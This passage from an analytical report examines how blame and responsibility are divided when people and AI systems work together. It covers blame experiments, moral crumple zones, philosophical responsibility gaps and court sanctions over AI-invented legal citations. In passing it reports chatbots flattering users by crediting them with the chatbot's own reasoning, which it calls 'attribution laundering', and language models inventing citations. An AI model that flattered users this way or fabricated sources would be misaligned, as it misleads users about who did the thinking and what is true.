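On the familiar puzzle, agreement among the reasoning agents was a fairly good sign that they were right. On the relabelled version they agreed about as often, but about three-quarters of the groups agreed on a wrong answer. Someone who had learned to trust their agreement on the first puzzle would have been badly misled on the second. The steady agreement is a more important finding than the drop in accuracy. The drop doesn't prove that the model had memorised the original puzzle, since the relabelled rule was also less natural, which may have made it harder.

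These results come mainly from one model and one kind of puzzle. With Qwen3-14B, a smaller model from a different developer, fewer groups reached agreement (65.7%), but those that did agreed on a wrong answer more often than on a right one.

Shao also ran the original puzzle with the agents unable to see each other's messages. In chat mode, full agreement fell from 87% to 31%, so most of the agreement came from the agents influencing one another, as in Hutchins's simulation. In reasoning mode, it fell only from 100% to 91%. Those agents mostly reached the same answer without any contact, like the three analysts with their chatbot. Much of that agreement probably arose because the puzzle is well known and the model could solve it. Still, discussion contributed little to the agreement, and a fifth agent of the same kind would mostly repeat the answer the group already had.

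## Whom do people blame when joint work with AI goes wrong?

Suppose the three analysts who asked the same chatbot recommend the new market, and the company loses money there. Psychologists study whom people blame in such cases by describing a mishap, usually an invented one, and asking participants how responsible each party is. The ratings help predict whom people will blame, but they cannot establish who deserves it. That depends on who could have prevented the error and whose job it was to prevent it, and participants can be wrong about both.

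In some experiments, people hold a human more responsible when an AI is involved, and in others less. Much of this apparent conflict comes from differences in what the researchers compared.

### A bank employee with an AI teammate

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 1,801 people in total. Participants read about a two-member team that handles loan applications at a bank and makes a mistake, but they weren't told which member caused it. The team consisted of an employee and a teammate, who was a person for half the participants and an AI for the other half. Participants then divided the responsibility on a slider from 0 (all on the teammate) to 100 (all on the employee). Some imagined being the employee, and others judged someone else.

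| Experiment | Mistake | Who the employee was | Score with a human teammate | Score with an AI teammate | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (302 people) | Discrimination | The participant | 40.8 | 47.8 | 0.24 |
| 2 (602 people) | Falsified financial data | Someone else | 51.4 | 64.6 | 0.71 |
| 2 | Wrong file numbers | Someone else | 53.8 | 65.0 | 0.60 |
| 3 (296 people) | Loans too large to repay | The participant | 48.5 | 58.9 | 0.52 |
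| 4 (601 people) | Discrimination | Someone else | 55.1 | 64.1 | 0.40 |
| 4 | Discrimination | The participant | 45.3 | 55.6 | 0.46 |

The effect size is the difference measured in standard deviations, and by convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. In every comparison, people assigned the employee more of the responsibility when the teammate was an AI. It made no significant difference whether the mistake was serious or only caused some overtime.

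People usually try to shift blame elsewhere, and participants did so here, assigning themselves 8 to 10 points less than they gave another employee in the same position. The most surprising result is that an AI teammate raised both scores by similar amounts. But participants risked nothing by accepting blame in an imaginary bank, and an employee who might lose their job could well answer differently.

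People took more responsibility with an AI teammate than with a human one. In the first experiment, though, they still assigned slightly more than half of the responsibility to the AI on average.

Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to perceived autonomy, meaning how free each team member seems to act independently. In the second experiment, participants saw the employee as much more autonomous than an AI teammate but only slightly more autonomous than a human one. Statistically, this accounted for about 5 of the 12 points of difference, leaving more than half of the effect unexplained. Participants' views of how much of a mind the teammate had did not explain the effect, nor did any feeling that AI threatened their self-worth. But the researchers measured perceived autonomy without varying it, so participants may have decided to blame the employee first and then rated that employee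 as freer.

The researchers also consider an even split the rational answer, since the description gives no reason to blame one member more than the other. That is true of causal responsibility, but a participant thinking about accountability could reasonably put more on the employee, because an AI cannot compensate a rejected applicant. The slider doesn't show which sense people had in mind. It also left out the bank's managers and the company that supplied the AI. All four experiments concerned bank loans, and the researchers did not register their plans in advance.

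### A driver with a warning system

*Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023) seems to have found the opposite. Participants read about a driver who reaches a junction in poor visibility while another car, which has priority, approaches from the right. The driver's car has an AI assistant that can warn the driver by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. The assistant is either on or off, and the two cars either crash or don't. In the main study, 746 people rated how responsible the driver and the assistant were on a scale from −100 to 100.

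After a crash, participants rated the driver 28 points less responsible if the AI assistant had been on than if it had been off, and rated the assistant 47 points more responsible. They still rated the driver 68 points more responsible than the assistant. It made no difference whether the assistant spoke or vibrated.

In a follow-up, 194 people read about the crash with the same kind of warning system, but without any mention of AI. Participants did not hold this system more responsible when it was switched on. Participants in both studies described the system as a tool, so calling it AI was apparently enough for people to assign it some of the responsibility. The effect on the driver is less clear, because the driver's rating also fell by 17 points when the ordinary system was on, although this fall was not significant in the researchers' model.

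So people assigned the driver less responsibility when an AI was involved, but assigned the bank employee more. These results are compatible because Longin and colleagues compared the AI with a device that was switched off, while Nyilasy and colleagues compared it with a human colleague. People seem to give an AI more responsibility than an ordinary device but less than a person in the same role. Neither team tested all three together, so this ordering is only a plausible interpretation of their results.

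The outcome also mattered. The active assistant's rating was 86 points higher when the driver avoided the crash than when the cars collided, while the driver's rating hardly changed, so the AI got much more credit than blame. According to Longin and colleagues, people also tend to see human advisers as more in control of good outcomes than of bad ones. Part of the difference may be fair, since a warning can help prevent a crash but doesn't cause one by failing to prevent it.

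### When the AI chooses the harmful act

The bank scenarios leave out what the AI did, and the car's assistant only gave warnings. The AI plays a much larger part in Carro and Lagnado's (2026) experiments, reported in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*. They described a person and an AI that together cause bank accounts to be hacked, and participants rated the blame of each separately from 0 to 100.

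| What happened | Blame for the person | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The person told the AI to make money by hacking | 87 | 47 |
| The person asked for money, and the AI chose to hack | 50 | 74 |
| The AI decided to seek money and chose to hack | 49 | 73 |
| The AI told the person to make money by hacking | 87 | 57 |
| The AI asked for money, and the person chose to hack | 94 | 26 |

When only the person or only the AI had chosen to commit the crime, participants put more blame on the one that had made that choice. When one ordered the hacking and the other carried it out, participants blamed the person more, whichever role the person had. Participants also judged a person more harshly than an AI for the same conduct. A person who chose to hack scored 94, and an AI that did so scored 74.

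This explains much of the difference from the bank experiments. If a description says the AI made the bad decision, people mostly blame the AI. If it doesn't say who decided, they seem to assume it was the member with more freedom to decide, and they usually think that is the human.

Blame also depends on who else appears in the story. When Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had skipped safety tests, participants gave the developer a large causal role and rated the user lower, but their ratings of the AI hardly changed. When the researchers instead described the AI as two components, a language model that plans and a tool that acts, the user's blame fell from 50 to 28, although the user had still only asked for money. A company might therefore reduce the blame on its users by accurately describing its system as a long chain of components.

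### Where the AI's share goes

Participants in these experiments could blame the AI, but a court cannot, because an AI is not a legal person. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how people reassign fault when they can no longer assign any to the AI. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two cases each, from a set of four that included a leaked manuscript and a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice. The jurors first divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI. They then learned that an AI cannot legally be at fault, and divided the fault again among the other three.

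About 36% of the jurors gave the AI some fault in at least one case. Three of them first assigned 10% of the fault for the leaked manuscript to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. All three then reduced the AI's share to zero. One moved it all to the company. Another raised the other shares in proportion, to 12% for the victim, 47% for the company and 41% for the user. The third raised the victim's share to 25% and the user's to 45%, and lowered the company's to 30%.

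In 71 of the 97 divisions that had blamed the AI, jurors moved at least part of its share to the victim or the user. Many of these jurors had only scaled up the remaining shares in proportion. When the researchers allowed for that, the victim or the user still gained blame in 26 of 95 divisions. No comparison group repeated the task with the AI still on the list, so some of the changes may be second thoughts. If real jurors behave similarly, some victims will receive less compensation because jurors moved fault to them that they had first assigned to the AI.

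Nguyen and colleagues also mention two studies of self-driving cars that seem to conflict. Awad and colleagues found that people blamed the automated member of a driving team less when both drivers made mistakes, while Franklin and colleagues found that people blamed automated drivers more in the situations they tested. Here too, the answer depends on which cases the researchers compare.

### Moral crumple zones

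*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that when an automated system fails, the operator closest to the failure can take the blame despite having had little control. The title refers to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator similarly protects the technology's reputation by taking the blame.

One of Elish's cases is the accident at Three Mile Island. Early on 28 March 1979, two workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off part of the plant's water supply, and the reactor shut itself down as designed. A relief valve then opened to reduce the pressure and failed to close, so cooling water drained away. The backup supply was blocked because workers had left a valve closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this. The operators had no direct reading of the cooling water level and had to infer it from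 another tank. That tank stayed full, so they concluded that there was too much water and turned off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted.

Less than two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on "human error" in a front-page headline. The plant's managers had known about the clogging for weeks and kept the reactor running. A presidential commission described problems throughout the system, but also wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures".

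The operators helped to cause the accident, since the emergency pumps would have kept running if they had not intervened. But Elish argues that they received far more blame than their control over events justified. This seems right, because the instruments gave them false information. Case histories can't show how often this happens, though, and Elish also describes a case where it didn't. In the 1980s a software fault in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses. The press blamed the computer, and lawsuits targeted the manufacturer. The public heard of the overdoses only after investigators had spent months looking for the cause, and the technicians had almost no way of noticing the fault. Operators probably face a greater risk of excessive blame when the public wants an immediate explanation and the operators visibly could have acted.

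Both conditions held in 2018, when a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software failed to recognise the pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled the car's original automatic braking. Yet within days the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. The case is less clear than Three Mile Island because the driver may have been watching a video.

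The bank experiments fit this pattern, but they don't show that people blamed the employee unfairly, because the descriptions didn't include how much control the employee had.

### When overseers feel responsible

Operators may not see their own position as others do. In *Don't blame me* (2026), Faas, Uth and colleagues had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each time, the screen showed six possible actions, and an AI disabled any it classified as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one available, depending on the participant's group. Participants had seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all. In the last emergency, the drone crashed whatever they chose.

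Participants with a single option felt less responsible for the crash than the others. They also felt that they had contributed less to it and had understood less about the situation, but they didn't hold the developer more responsible. Participants with two options felt about as responsible as those with six.

None of them could have prevented that crash by choosing a different action, so what they felt depended on having a choice, even a useless one. Faas and colleagues warn that designers might exploit this by offering pseudo-choices that cannot resolve the problem. An overseer with such a choice might accept blame that belongs to the designer. Participants in the single-option group could still reject the AI's proposal, but they rarely did. An outsider who learns only that a person approved the action might blame that person anyway, although the experiment didn't test this.

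There is also a conflict with safety. The AI always left the correct action available, and in the first nine emergencies only the group with one option made significantly better decisions than the others. The participants were not trained drone operators and nothing real was at stake, so professional overseers might feel differently.

### Can a chatbot make users overrate their own contribution?

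People can misjudge credit as well as blame. In *Dead Cognitions*, an essay written with the chatbot Claude, Tuor (2026) argues that chatbots often do most of the thinking and then credit the user with it. The essay calls this "attribution laundering".

When a user asks a muddled question, a chatbot could say that the user has confused two issues and then separate them. Or it could say that the user is touching on an important tension, and present the same analysis as what they were getting at. Tuor expects people to prefer the second answer almost every time, so training on human approval would encourage it. This answer flatters users by crediting them with the chatbot's idea, whereas ordinary flattery exaggerates how good an idea is. Users may also be less inclined to question a conclusion they think is their own.

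The argument is plausible, but the essay reports no experiment. The closest evidence is *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), which tested whether people remember what they created with AI and what they created without it. They remembered less accurately when AI had been involved, especially if it had supplied only the idea or only the elaboration. In those mixed cases, the odds of correctly naming the source of an elaboration were more than 60% lower than when people had done everything themselves. Participants also overestimated how well they remembered. The study shows that people lose track of who contributed what, but it doesn't show that a chatbot's compliments are the reason.

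Tuor also published the prompts behind the essay. In one, Tuor objected that Claude had credited Tuor with noticing a gap in earlier research, when Claude had done the literature review. In the same message, Tuor complained that Claude had mislabelled Tuor's own idea of colouring the text by author. Claude apparently gave Tuor too much credit in one place and too little in another, which looks more like confusion than systematic flattery, though one conversation is weak evidence.

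A direct test would be fairly easy. Researchers could give half the users a chatbot that uses phrases like "building on your insight" and give the other half a chatbot that provides the same content without them. They could then compare each user's estimate of their own contribution with the transcript.

### What misplaced blame costs

Misplaced blame is unfair to the person who receives it and can lead people to fix the wrong thing. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) studied this with a naval strategy game. Each of the 26 players had five aircraft and two AI advisers, one for defence and one for attack. Every minute, the player decided how many aircraft to send to each side. Games lasted up to seven minutes, so it was hard to tell which decision had determined the result.

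Scores depended mainly on when players launched their defending aircraft, and launching them late and gradually worked best. The defence adviser recommended launching them early and together. After a bad game, however, players often kept their defence as it was and delayed their attack, in effect overruling the attack adviser. The timing of the attack mattered less to their scores.

The sample is small, and the "best" strategy is only the one that scored highest in these games. Parakh and Feigh also inferred blame from how people played and did not analyse the players' own explanations. The results are therefore better evidence that players changed the wrong decision than that they consciously blamed the wrong adviser.

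This can also happen in an organisation. Suppose a bank's AI has learned to reject qualified applicants from one group, and the bank dismisses the employee who worked with it. The next employee will receive the same recommendations. Nyilasy and colleagues warn of such "distorted learning" when the real fault is in the model or the wider system. Blaming the AI can be just as unhelpful. If the charity with the sleep course replaced its chatbot, the new one would still receive notes without the survey's numbers.

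As Elish recounts, the aviation safety expert Jerome Lederer argued in 1974 that the label "pilot error" doesn't explain why an accident happened. He wanted investigators to use more specific categories, such as pilot error induced by the design of the aircraft. At Three Mile Island, the equivalent would be operator error induced by the design of the control room. Replacing the operators would not fix the problem, because the next crew would still have no direct reading of the water level.

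## Who should answer for an error that no one person made?

Deciding who should answer for an error is hardest when everyone involved has a decent excuse. With the charity's sleep course, the worker had relied on the chatbot's wording, the chatbot had only the worker's notes, and the data officer was on leave. If each person gets only as much blame as their own step deserves, a fairly serious error may result in very little blame.

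Philosophers have studied why responsibility is hard to assign when many people contribute to an error, or when it involves a machine that nobody can fully predict. Courts now face both problems at once because lawyers keep filing briefs with citations that AI invented.

### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the "problem of many hands" in a 1980 article on the moral responsibility of public officials. He argued that because so many officials contribute to a government's decisions, it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result.

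Thompson rejected two common answers. One holds the person at the top responsible, as when a minister resigns over something that happened far below. But that person may have known nothing and controlled little. The other spreads responsibility over the whole group, which treats an official who objected to a plan the same as one who pushed it through.

He himself proposed judging each official separately, by asking whether they contributed to the outcome and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses them. Ignorance is no excuse if the official should have known better. On this view, one person's responsibility doesn't shrink because other people also contributed. If two mechanics each notice a missing bolt and say nothing, each is as much to blame as if they alone had noticed it.

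The bank experiments obscured this point because participants had to use a slider to divide a fixed 100 points between two team members. Unlike a bill for damages, blame doesn't have to be divided that way.

Thompson's test works well when someone was careless, but less well for the charity, where each step was close to reasonable and the test may excuse everyone. Thompson later argued that organisations should make particular people responsible for overseeing how the organisation is designed. The charity's director might then have to answer for a process in which the only check was lost when one person went on holiday.

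### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias described the responsibility gap in 2004. We normally hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they knew enough about its behaviour and could control it. A machine that learns from experience can follow rules that its maker never wrote and its operator can't read. Matthias concluded that in some cases it would be unfair to blame either of them, and blaming the machine makes no sense. Society would have to either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that sometimes nobody is responsible.

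A responsibility gap differs from the problem of many hands because it can arise with just one operator and one machine, whereas the problem of many hands can arise in a ministry without computers.

One reply is that Matthias requires too much foresight for responsibility. A lawyer can't predict which citation a language model will invent, but any lawyer can know that models sometimes invent them. Similarly, dog owners can't predict when their dog will bite someone, but they can keep it on a lead. The lawyer also controls whether to check the output before using it.

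I think this reply succeeds for most written work, because there is usually time to check a document before anyone relies on it. It is weaker when a machine acts within seconds, or when nobody has a practical way to test its output.

Other philosophers deny the gap on different grounds. Sven Nyholm argues that today's machines act under human supervision, so we should look for the people who set a machine's goals and can stop or change it. Daniel Tigard argues that holding someone responsible can mean demanding explanations and changes as well as blaming them, and that these practices are flexible enough to cope with new technology.

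Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci think there are several gaps, including a lack of anyone to blame, a lack of anyone who can explain a decision, and a lack of anyone who feels obliged to prevent harm. Each gap has a different remedy. An organisation can close the last one by giving someone that duty before anything goes wrong. It can also agree in advance to pay for a machine's mistakes, much as employers pay for harm their employees cause at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong.

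Neither remedy identifies anyone to blame. People may still want to punish someone, which creates what John Danaher calls a "retribution gap", and the nearest human could become the scapegoat, as in Elish's moral crumple zones. But even if no one is guilty, a victim can receive compensation and an explanation, and an organisation can fix its process.

Duties also have to go to people who can carry them out. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that badly designed oversight can give people "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm". They hold that oversight never arises by accident, and that an organisation has to choose the overseers, train them and divide the work between them. In their hospital example, a radiologist corrects errors in one patient's AI-generated report, a system designer watches for a decline in the AI's performance over many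 patients, and a compliance officer can require the hospital to retrain the AI. If the AI slowly gets worse at reading one type of scan, the designer is better placed to notice than a radiologist who sees one report at a time.

### Three reviewers and a claim that two of them reject

Sometimes a group reaches a conclusion that most of its members reject, even though everyone reasons correctly from their own beliefs. Christian List and Philip Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. Suppose three reviewers must decide whether a paper's claim holds, and they agree that it holds only if the method is valid and the data fit.

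| Reviewer | The method is valid | The data fit | So the claim holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each reviewer is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. In 2002, List and Pettit proved that this problem extends beyond majority voting. No method can guarantee a complete and consistent set of group judgements on linked questions like these if it accepts every consistent set of individual opinions, gives all members equal weight and treats all propositions alike.

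If the panel votes on the premises and draws the conclusion from them, it accepts the claim against the view of two reviewers. If it votes only on the conclusion, it rejects the claim but can't give a reason that a majority supports.

Suppose the panel votes on the premises, publishes the claim, and later learns that the method was flawed, although the data did fit. A and B were wrong about the method. B thought the claim was unsupported, but B's vote on the method helped it pass. C did nothing wrong but is still causally responsible for the error, because the claim would have failed without C's correct vote on the data.

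List and Pettit conclude that a group which needs consistent views can't adopt the majority view of its members on every question. Its view on a particular claim may differ from that of most members, so List and Pettit think it makes sense to treat some organised groups as agents with views of their own. Pettit adds that such groups can be fit to be held responsible. If we blamed only individuals, people could organise themselves so that the group does harm while no member is fully at fault.

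I think the three votes and the voting rule, which someone chose, fully explain what happened, but that doesn't remove the case for making the panel answer for it. The claim went out under the panel's name, and only the panel, or the journal behind it, can retract it. We can also make the panel answer without thinking badly of C.

Suppose each reviewer has an independent 80% chance of judging each of a claim's two premises correctly. If one premise is false, voting on the premises accepts the claim about 9% of the time, and voting on the conclusion accepts it about 7% of the time. If both premises are true, voting on the premises accepts the claim about 80% of the time, and voting on the conclusion about 70%. Whoever chooses the rule is therefore choosing between accepting more false claims and rejecting more true ones, and should answer for that choice.

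If an AI replaces C and its vote gets a false claim accepted, nobody can demand compensation from the AI, so A, B and whoever gave it a vote have to answer for the error. An AI that judges each question in a separate conversation might also accept both premises but reject the conclusion, and perhaps nobody will ask it to reconcile those judgments.

The worst case is an AI that always gives the same answers as A, perhaps because A used the same model to prepare. They outvote B on everything, so the panel performs exactly as A would alone. When one premise is false, it accepts the claim 16% of the time instead of 9% or 7%. The dilemma also disappears, because two reviewers who give identical, consistent answers always form a consistent majority. The panel would look more orderly, but it would no longer produce a contradiction that might have led someone to recheck the reasoning.

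### A "collective debacle"

*Lacey v. State Farm* is a California lawsuit about insurance coverage. The law firms Ellis George and K&L Gates represented the plaintiff, Jackie Lacey. The court had appointed Michael Wilner, a retired judge, as special master to handle disputes over evidence. In April 2025, he asked both sides for short briefs on whether he should privately inspect documents that the insurer said were confidential.

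A senior lawyer at Ellis George was preparing for another trial and had little time. The lawyer put together an outline using Google's Gemini and two legal research tools, CoCounsel and Westlaw Precision. On 9 April the lawyer emailed the outline to K&L Gates without mentioning AI, and nobody there asked where the citations had come from.

An associate at K&L Gates wrote the draft. The associate had once worked at Ellis George, thought highly of its standards and assumed that someone there had already checked the outline, but did verify the cases they found themselves. A partner at K&L Gates read the draft and made general comments, assuming that Ellis George would check the citations before filing. The senior lawyer at Ellis George assumed that the people drafting the brief would check them.

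Each assumption was understandable given what that person knew, but together they meant that nobody checked. About nine of the 27 legal citations in the ten-page brief were wrong in some way. At least two of the cases did not exist, and several quotations were invented.

Wilner found the arguments persuasive enough to look up the cases. He couldn't find two of the cited sources and emailed the lawyers that afternoon. Within about two hours they filed a new version without those two, which the associate said had been "inadvertently included". About half a dozen AI errors remained. The lawyers had checked the brief against Wilner's email instead of the cases, the same mistake the pilots make when they check their dials against the wrong speed card.

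Wilner learned about the AI only when he ordered sworn explanations. The firms then made opposite excuses. K&L Gates pointed out that it had used no AI, had not signed or filed the brief, and had no reason to doubt a trusted colleague. Ellis George replied that its lawyer had not been the main author and had expected the authors to check. The senior lawyer did accept responsibility, "whether cite-checking was my responsibility or not". Five days into the work, the two firms had still not settled whose job cite-checking was.

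In his order of May 2025, Wilner called the affair a "collective debacle". He identified three failures: the undisclosed use of AI, the lack of any citation check, and the new filing that still hid the AI's role, which he thought was perhaps the worst. He found that together they amounted to recklessness with an improper purpose.

He rejected the plaintiff's briefs and refused the access to evidence that they had sought. He also ordered the firms to pay $31,100 ($26,100 for his own fees and $5,000 towards the insurer's legal costs). The firms were jointly and severally liable, so the insurer could collect the full amount from either one and leave the two to settle their shares. He imposed no penalty on any individual lawyer, because he found their admissions and apologies sincere.

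The order makes good sense given the three kinds of responsibility. Both firms helped cause the error. The lawyers hadn't assigned anyone to do the checking, and Wilner didn't let either firm benefit from that. He made the firms pay without working out exactly how much each person had contributed to the error.

The result for Lacey is harder to defend. Wilner wrote that she was clearly not at fault, and he protected her from the bill. But she lost her request for evidence because of what her lawyers had done. Wilner expected lawyers to stop using fake law if it made their clients lose a motion or a case. He may be right, but much of the harm from that deterrence falls on the client.

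### What a signature does

Courts have long dealt with unassigned checks by making the person who signs a document responsible for checking it. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who presents a document to a court certifies that its legal arguments have a basis in law, as far as the lawyer knows after a reasonable inquiry. The signer has this role responsibility before anyone knows whether the document contains an error, and keeps it whether a colleague, a student or a chatbot introduced the error.

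In *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc* (2026), the US District Court for the District of Kansas called a signing lawyer's duty to check citations "nondelegable". The signer can ask someone else to check them, but is still responsible if that person doesn't. The court also judged the signer's conduct by what a reasonable lawyer would have done, so an honest belief that a colleague had checked the citations was no defence.

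Time pressure doesn't excuse an error either. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, reprints a ruling about someone who rushed to file an AI-generated document because they believed a deadline was near. The judge wrote that everyone who files a document must verify its contents, "Full stop", and that the filer could have asked for more time.

Holding the signer responsible avoids most of the responsibility gap. The court doesn't have to find out how a model came to invent a case or whether anyone could have predicted it, because the signer is at fault for filing without checking. Rule 11 allows sanctions against lawyers, their firms and the parties, so the companies that made the AI tools could not have been sanctioned under it in *Lacey*.

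A signature is only useful if the signer checked the document. In *Lacey*, the senior lawyer at Ellis George had signed both versions of the brief. If people sign as a formality, we know whom to fine, but the rule prevents few errors. Extra signatures can falsely reassure readers, since a brief with five names appears to have had five careful readers.

Some judges now expect opposing lawyers to check citations too. The ABA Journal reports that courts have admonished lawyers for failing to notice fake citations in their opponents' filings, and in at least two cases refused them legal fees or other relief. Opponents have a strong motive to find errors, so their checks are probably effective. But this makes an innocent party do unpaid work, and it would be bad if the lawyers who file a brief came to rely on these checks.

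### Five signatures, four fines

In the Kansas case, a patent dispute, Judge Julie Robinson considered each lawyer separately, unlike in *Lacey*. One of the plaintiff's lawyers, who had two close relatives in hospital, had used ChatGPT to find supporting cases. In one request, the lawyer asked it to act as a judge and write an order in the client's favour. The brief contained eleven groups of faulty citations, quotations or descriptions of cases, some of which also appeared in a second brief. The opposing side's lawyers found the errors.

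All five lawyers who signed had violated Rule 11, and the court publicly admonished them all. Robinson then set the other penalties according to each lawyer's relative fault.

| Lawyer | Part in the main faulty brief | Further sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Main author | Used ChatGPT and didn't verify what it supplied | $5,000 fine, loss of permission to appear in the court, and a duty to report to disciplinary authorities and file new checking procedures |
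| Lead lawyer | Signed without reading | $3,000 fine and a duty to introduce checking procedures at the firm |
| Senior colleague | Signed without reading, and was on holiday at the time of filing | $3,000 fine |
| Local counsel | Read and filed it without checking citations | $1,000 fine |
| Junior associate | Made small edits | None |

The document's main author asked the court to punish nobody else. Robinson nevertheless fined the lead lawyer and the senior colleague three times as much as local counsel, who had at least read the document. The two had contributed nothing to the text, so the request would have been fair if only causes mattered. But they had signed the document without ever opening it, and neither admitted any failure. Robinson pointed out that they could have avoided the risk by not signing.

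The junior associate had technically broken the rule too. Robinson spared the associate a fine because the senior lawyers had asked for light edits, not a check of the law, and because an associate can't easily challenge a colleague with 30 years' experience. This seems fair, since people are less to blame for failing in a duty when they lack the standing to carry it out.

The lead lawyer's firm banned its staff from using AI to write court documents. K&L Gates had blocked AI tools for lawyers without special training. Neither policy helped, because the text came from a colleague at another firm. Robinson therefore required procedures for checking citations from any source, which would also catch human mistakes.

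### Other ways to divide the fault

Judges in later cases have reached different results. In November 2026, a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over AI-generated citations. According to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, the judge issued $3,000 sanctions against only two of them. The third was local counsel (a lawyer from the district who vouches for colleagues from elsewhere), who had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors. In Kansas, local counsel had also received the briefs on the day they were due and accepted responsibility, but still paid $1,000.

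Delaware's Court of Chancery, a state court for business disputes, decided another case that month, *Leiske v. Kidd*. In January 2026, the defendants had pointed out invented quotations and legal claims in the plaintiffs' brief. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the lawyer who signed the brief admitted the next day to using AI without verifying the citations. The lawyer filed a corrected version that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases.

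This lawyer chaired the firm's AI subcommittee and had left the citation checks to a junior lawyer and a paralegal. Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500* (2026) reports that the court fined the lawyer and decided not to penalise the firm. In *Lacey*, the firms paid instead of the individuals.

Other courts have combined the two approaches. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes a court that publicly reprimanded both a lawyer and the firm and ordered them to pay more than $47,000 in the other side's legal fees. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that, after errors in three filings, a federal judge in Massachusetts barred one lawyer from representing the plaintiffs and ordered the lawyer to pay up to $10,000 in costs.

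Some of the variation is reasonable, because the lawyers differed in how much they checked, how quickly they admitted the problem and whether they repeated it. Some of it probably depends on the judge. Two local counsel who did much the same thing can now expect different outcomes, which makes it harder to know in advance what the role requires.

Judges are fairly consistent, though, in caring a great deal about what people do after they learn of an error. In *Lacey*, the second filing counted heavily against the firms, and in Kansas, local counsel's remorse reduced the fine. Brinsa describes a federal prosecutor who blamed AI-generated errors on a draft filed by mistake and did not mention the AI. Justice Department investigators found that the prosecutor had knowingly violated the duty to be honest with the court. Many people may have contributed to the original error, but usually only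 one or two decide how to explain it, so the problem of many hands is much smaller for the explanation.

### What the EU AI Act asks, and of whom

The European Union's AI Act also assigns duties in advance, but mostly to organisations. Its most detailed rules cover "high-risk" systems, which include AI for hiring, for assessing people's creditworthiness and for some decisions in education, policing and the courts.

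The provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, must manage the system's risks, use suitable data, document how the system works, and test its accuracy. It must also design the system so that people can oversee it, and give instructions that explain its limits.

The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, such as a bank. It has to follow the instructions, monitor how the system performs, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and report serious incidents. It must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system, or puts its own name on it, can take on the provider's duties.

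The Act requires the provider and the deployer to make it possible for overseers to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it), and reject the output or stop the system. It doesn't make the individual overseer liable for every error they miss. In this respect it is almost the opposite of Rule 11, which starts by placing responsibility on the person who signs.

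That seems a sensible starting point for a bank employee who works with a system someone else chose. It leaves open the empirical question of whether people can do what the Act expects of them.

Many of these duties do not apply yet. The Act's bans on practices such as social scoring have applied since February 2025, and its rules for providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Most high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay. Parliament and the member states' governments then negotiated over new dates of 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules. On that timetable, a bank doesn't yet have to meet the high-risk duties.

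The Act also contains little about most of the errors in this report, because a lawyer's brief, a charity's grant application and a scientist's abstract are not high-risk uses. A more relevant transparency rule applies to organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest. They must disclose that AI produced the text unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. Like Rule 11, this exemption encourages an organisation to name someone who will answer for the text, regardless of how it was produced.

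The Act also doesn't give victims a general right to compensation, which they have to seek under other laws. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses, so it wouldn't help a funder who had paid for a course because of an overclaim.

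### Should individuals or organisations answer?

Individual accountability seems fairer because it lets us distinguish the lawyer who used ChatGPT from the associate who added exhibit numbers. It also gives one person a strong reason to check. But it works badly when the organisation decides who that person is. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania (2026) considered a brief in which a new lawyer had used AI. The senior lawyer fired the new lawyer but did not explain why she herself had not read the cases. The judge asked why she had not treated the mistake as a lesson. Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026) reports that one lawyer had to pay $4,000 to a legal charity and the other to share their firm's new AI policy with a local lawyers' group.

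Sharing a penalty can weaken the incentive to check. As an invented example, suppose it costs $600 of a lawyer's time to check a brief, and an unchecked brief has a 10% chance of leading to a $10,000 penalty. The expected loss is $1,000, so a lawyer who would pay the whole penalty should check. If two lawyers would split the penalty, each expects to lose $500, and if five would split it, each expects to lose $200, so in either case no lawyer gains by paying for the check alone.

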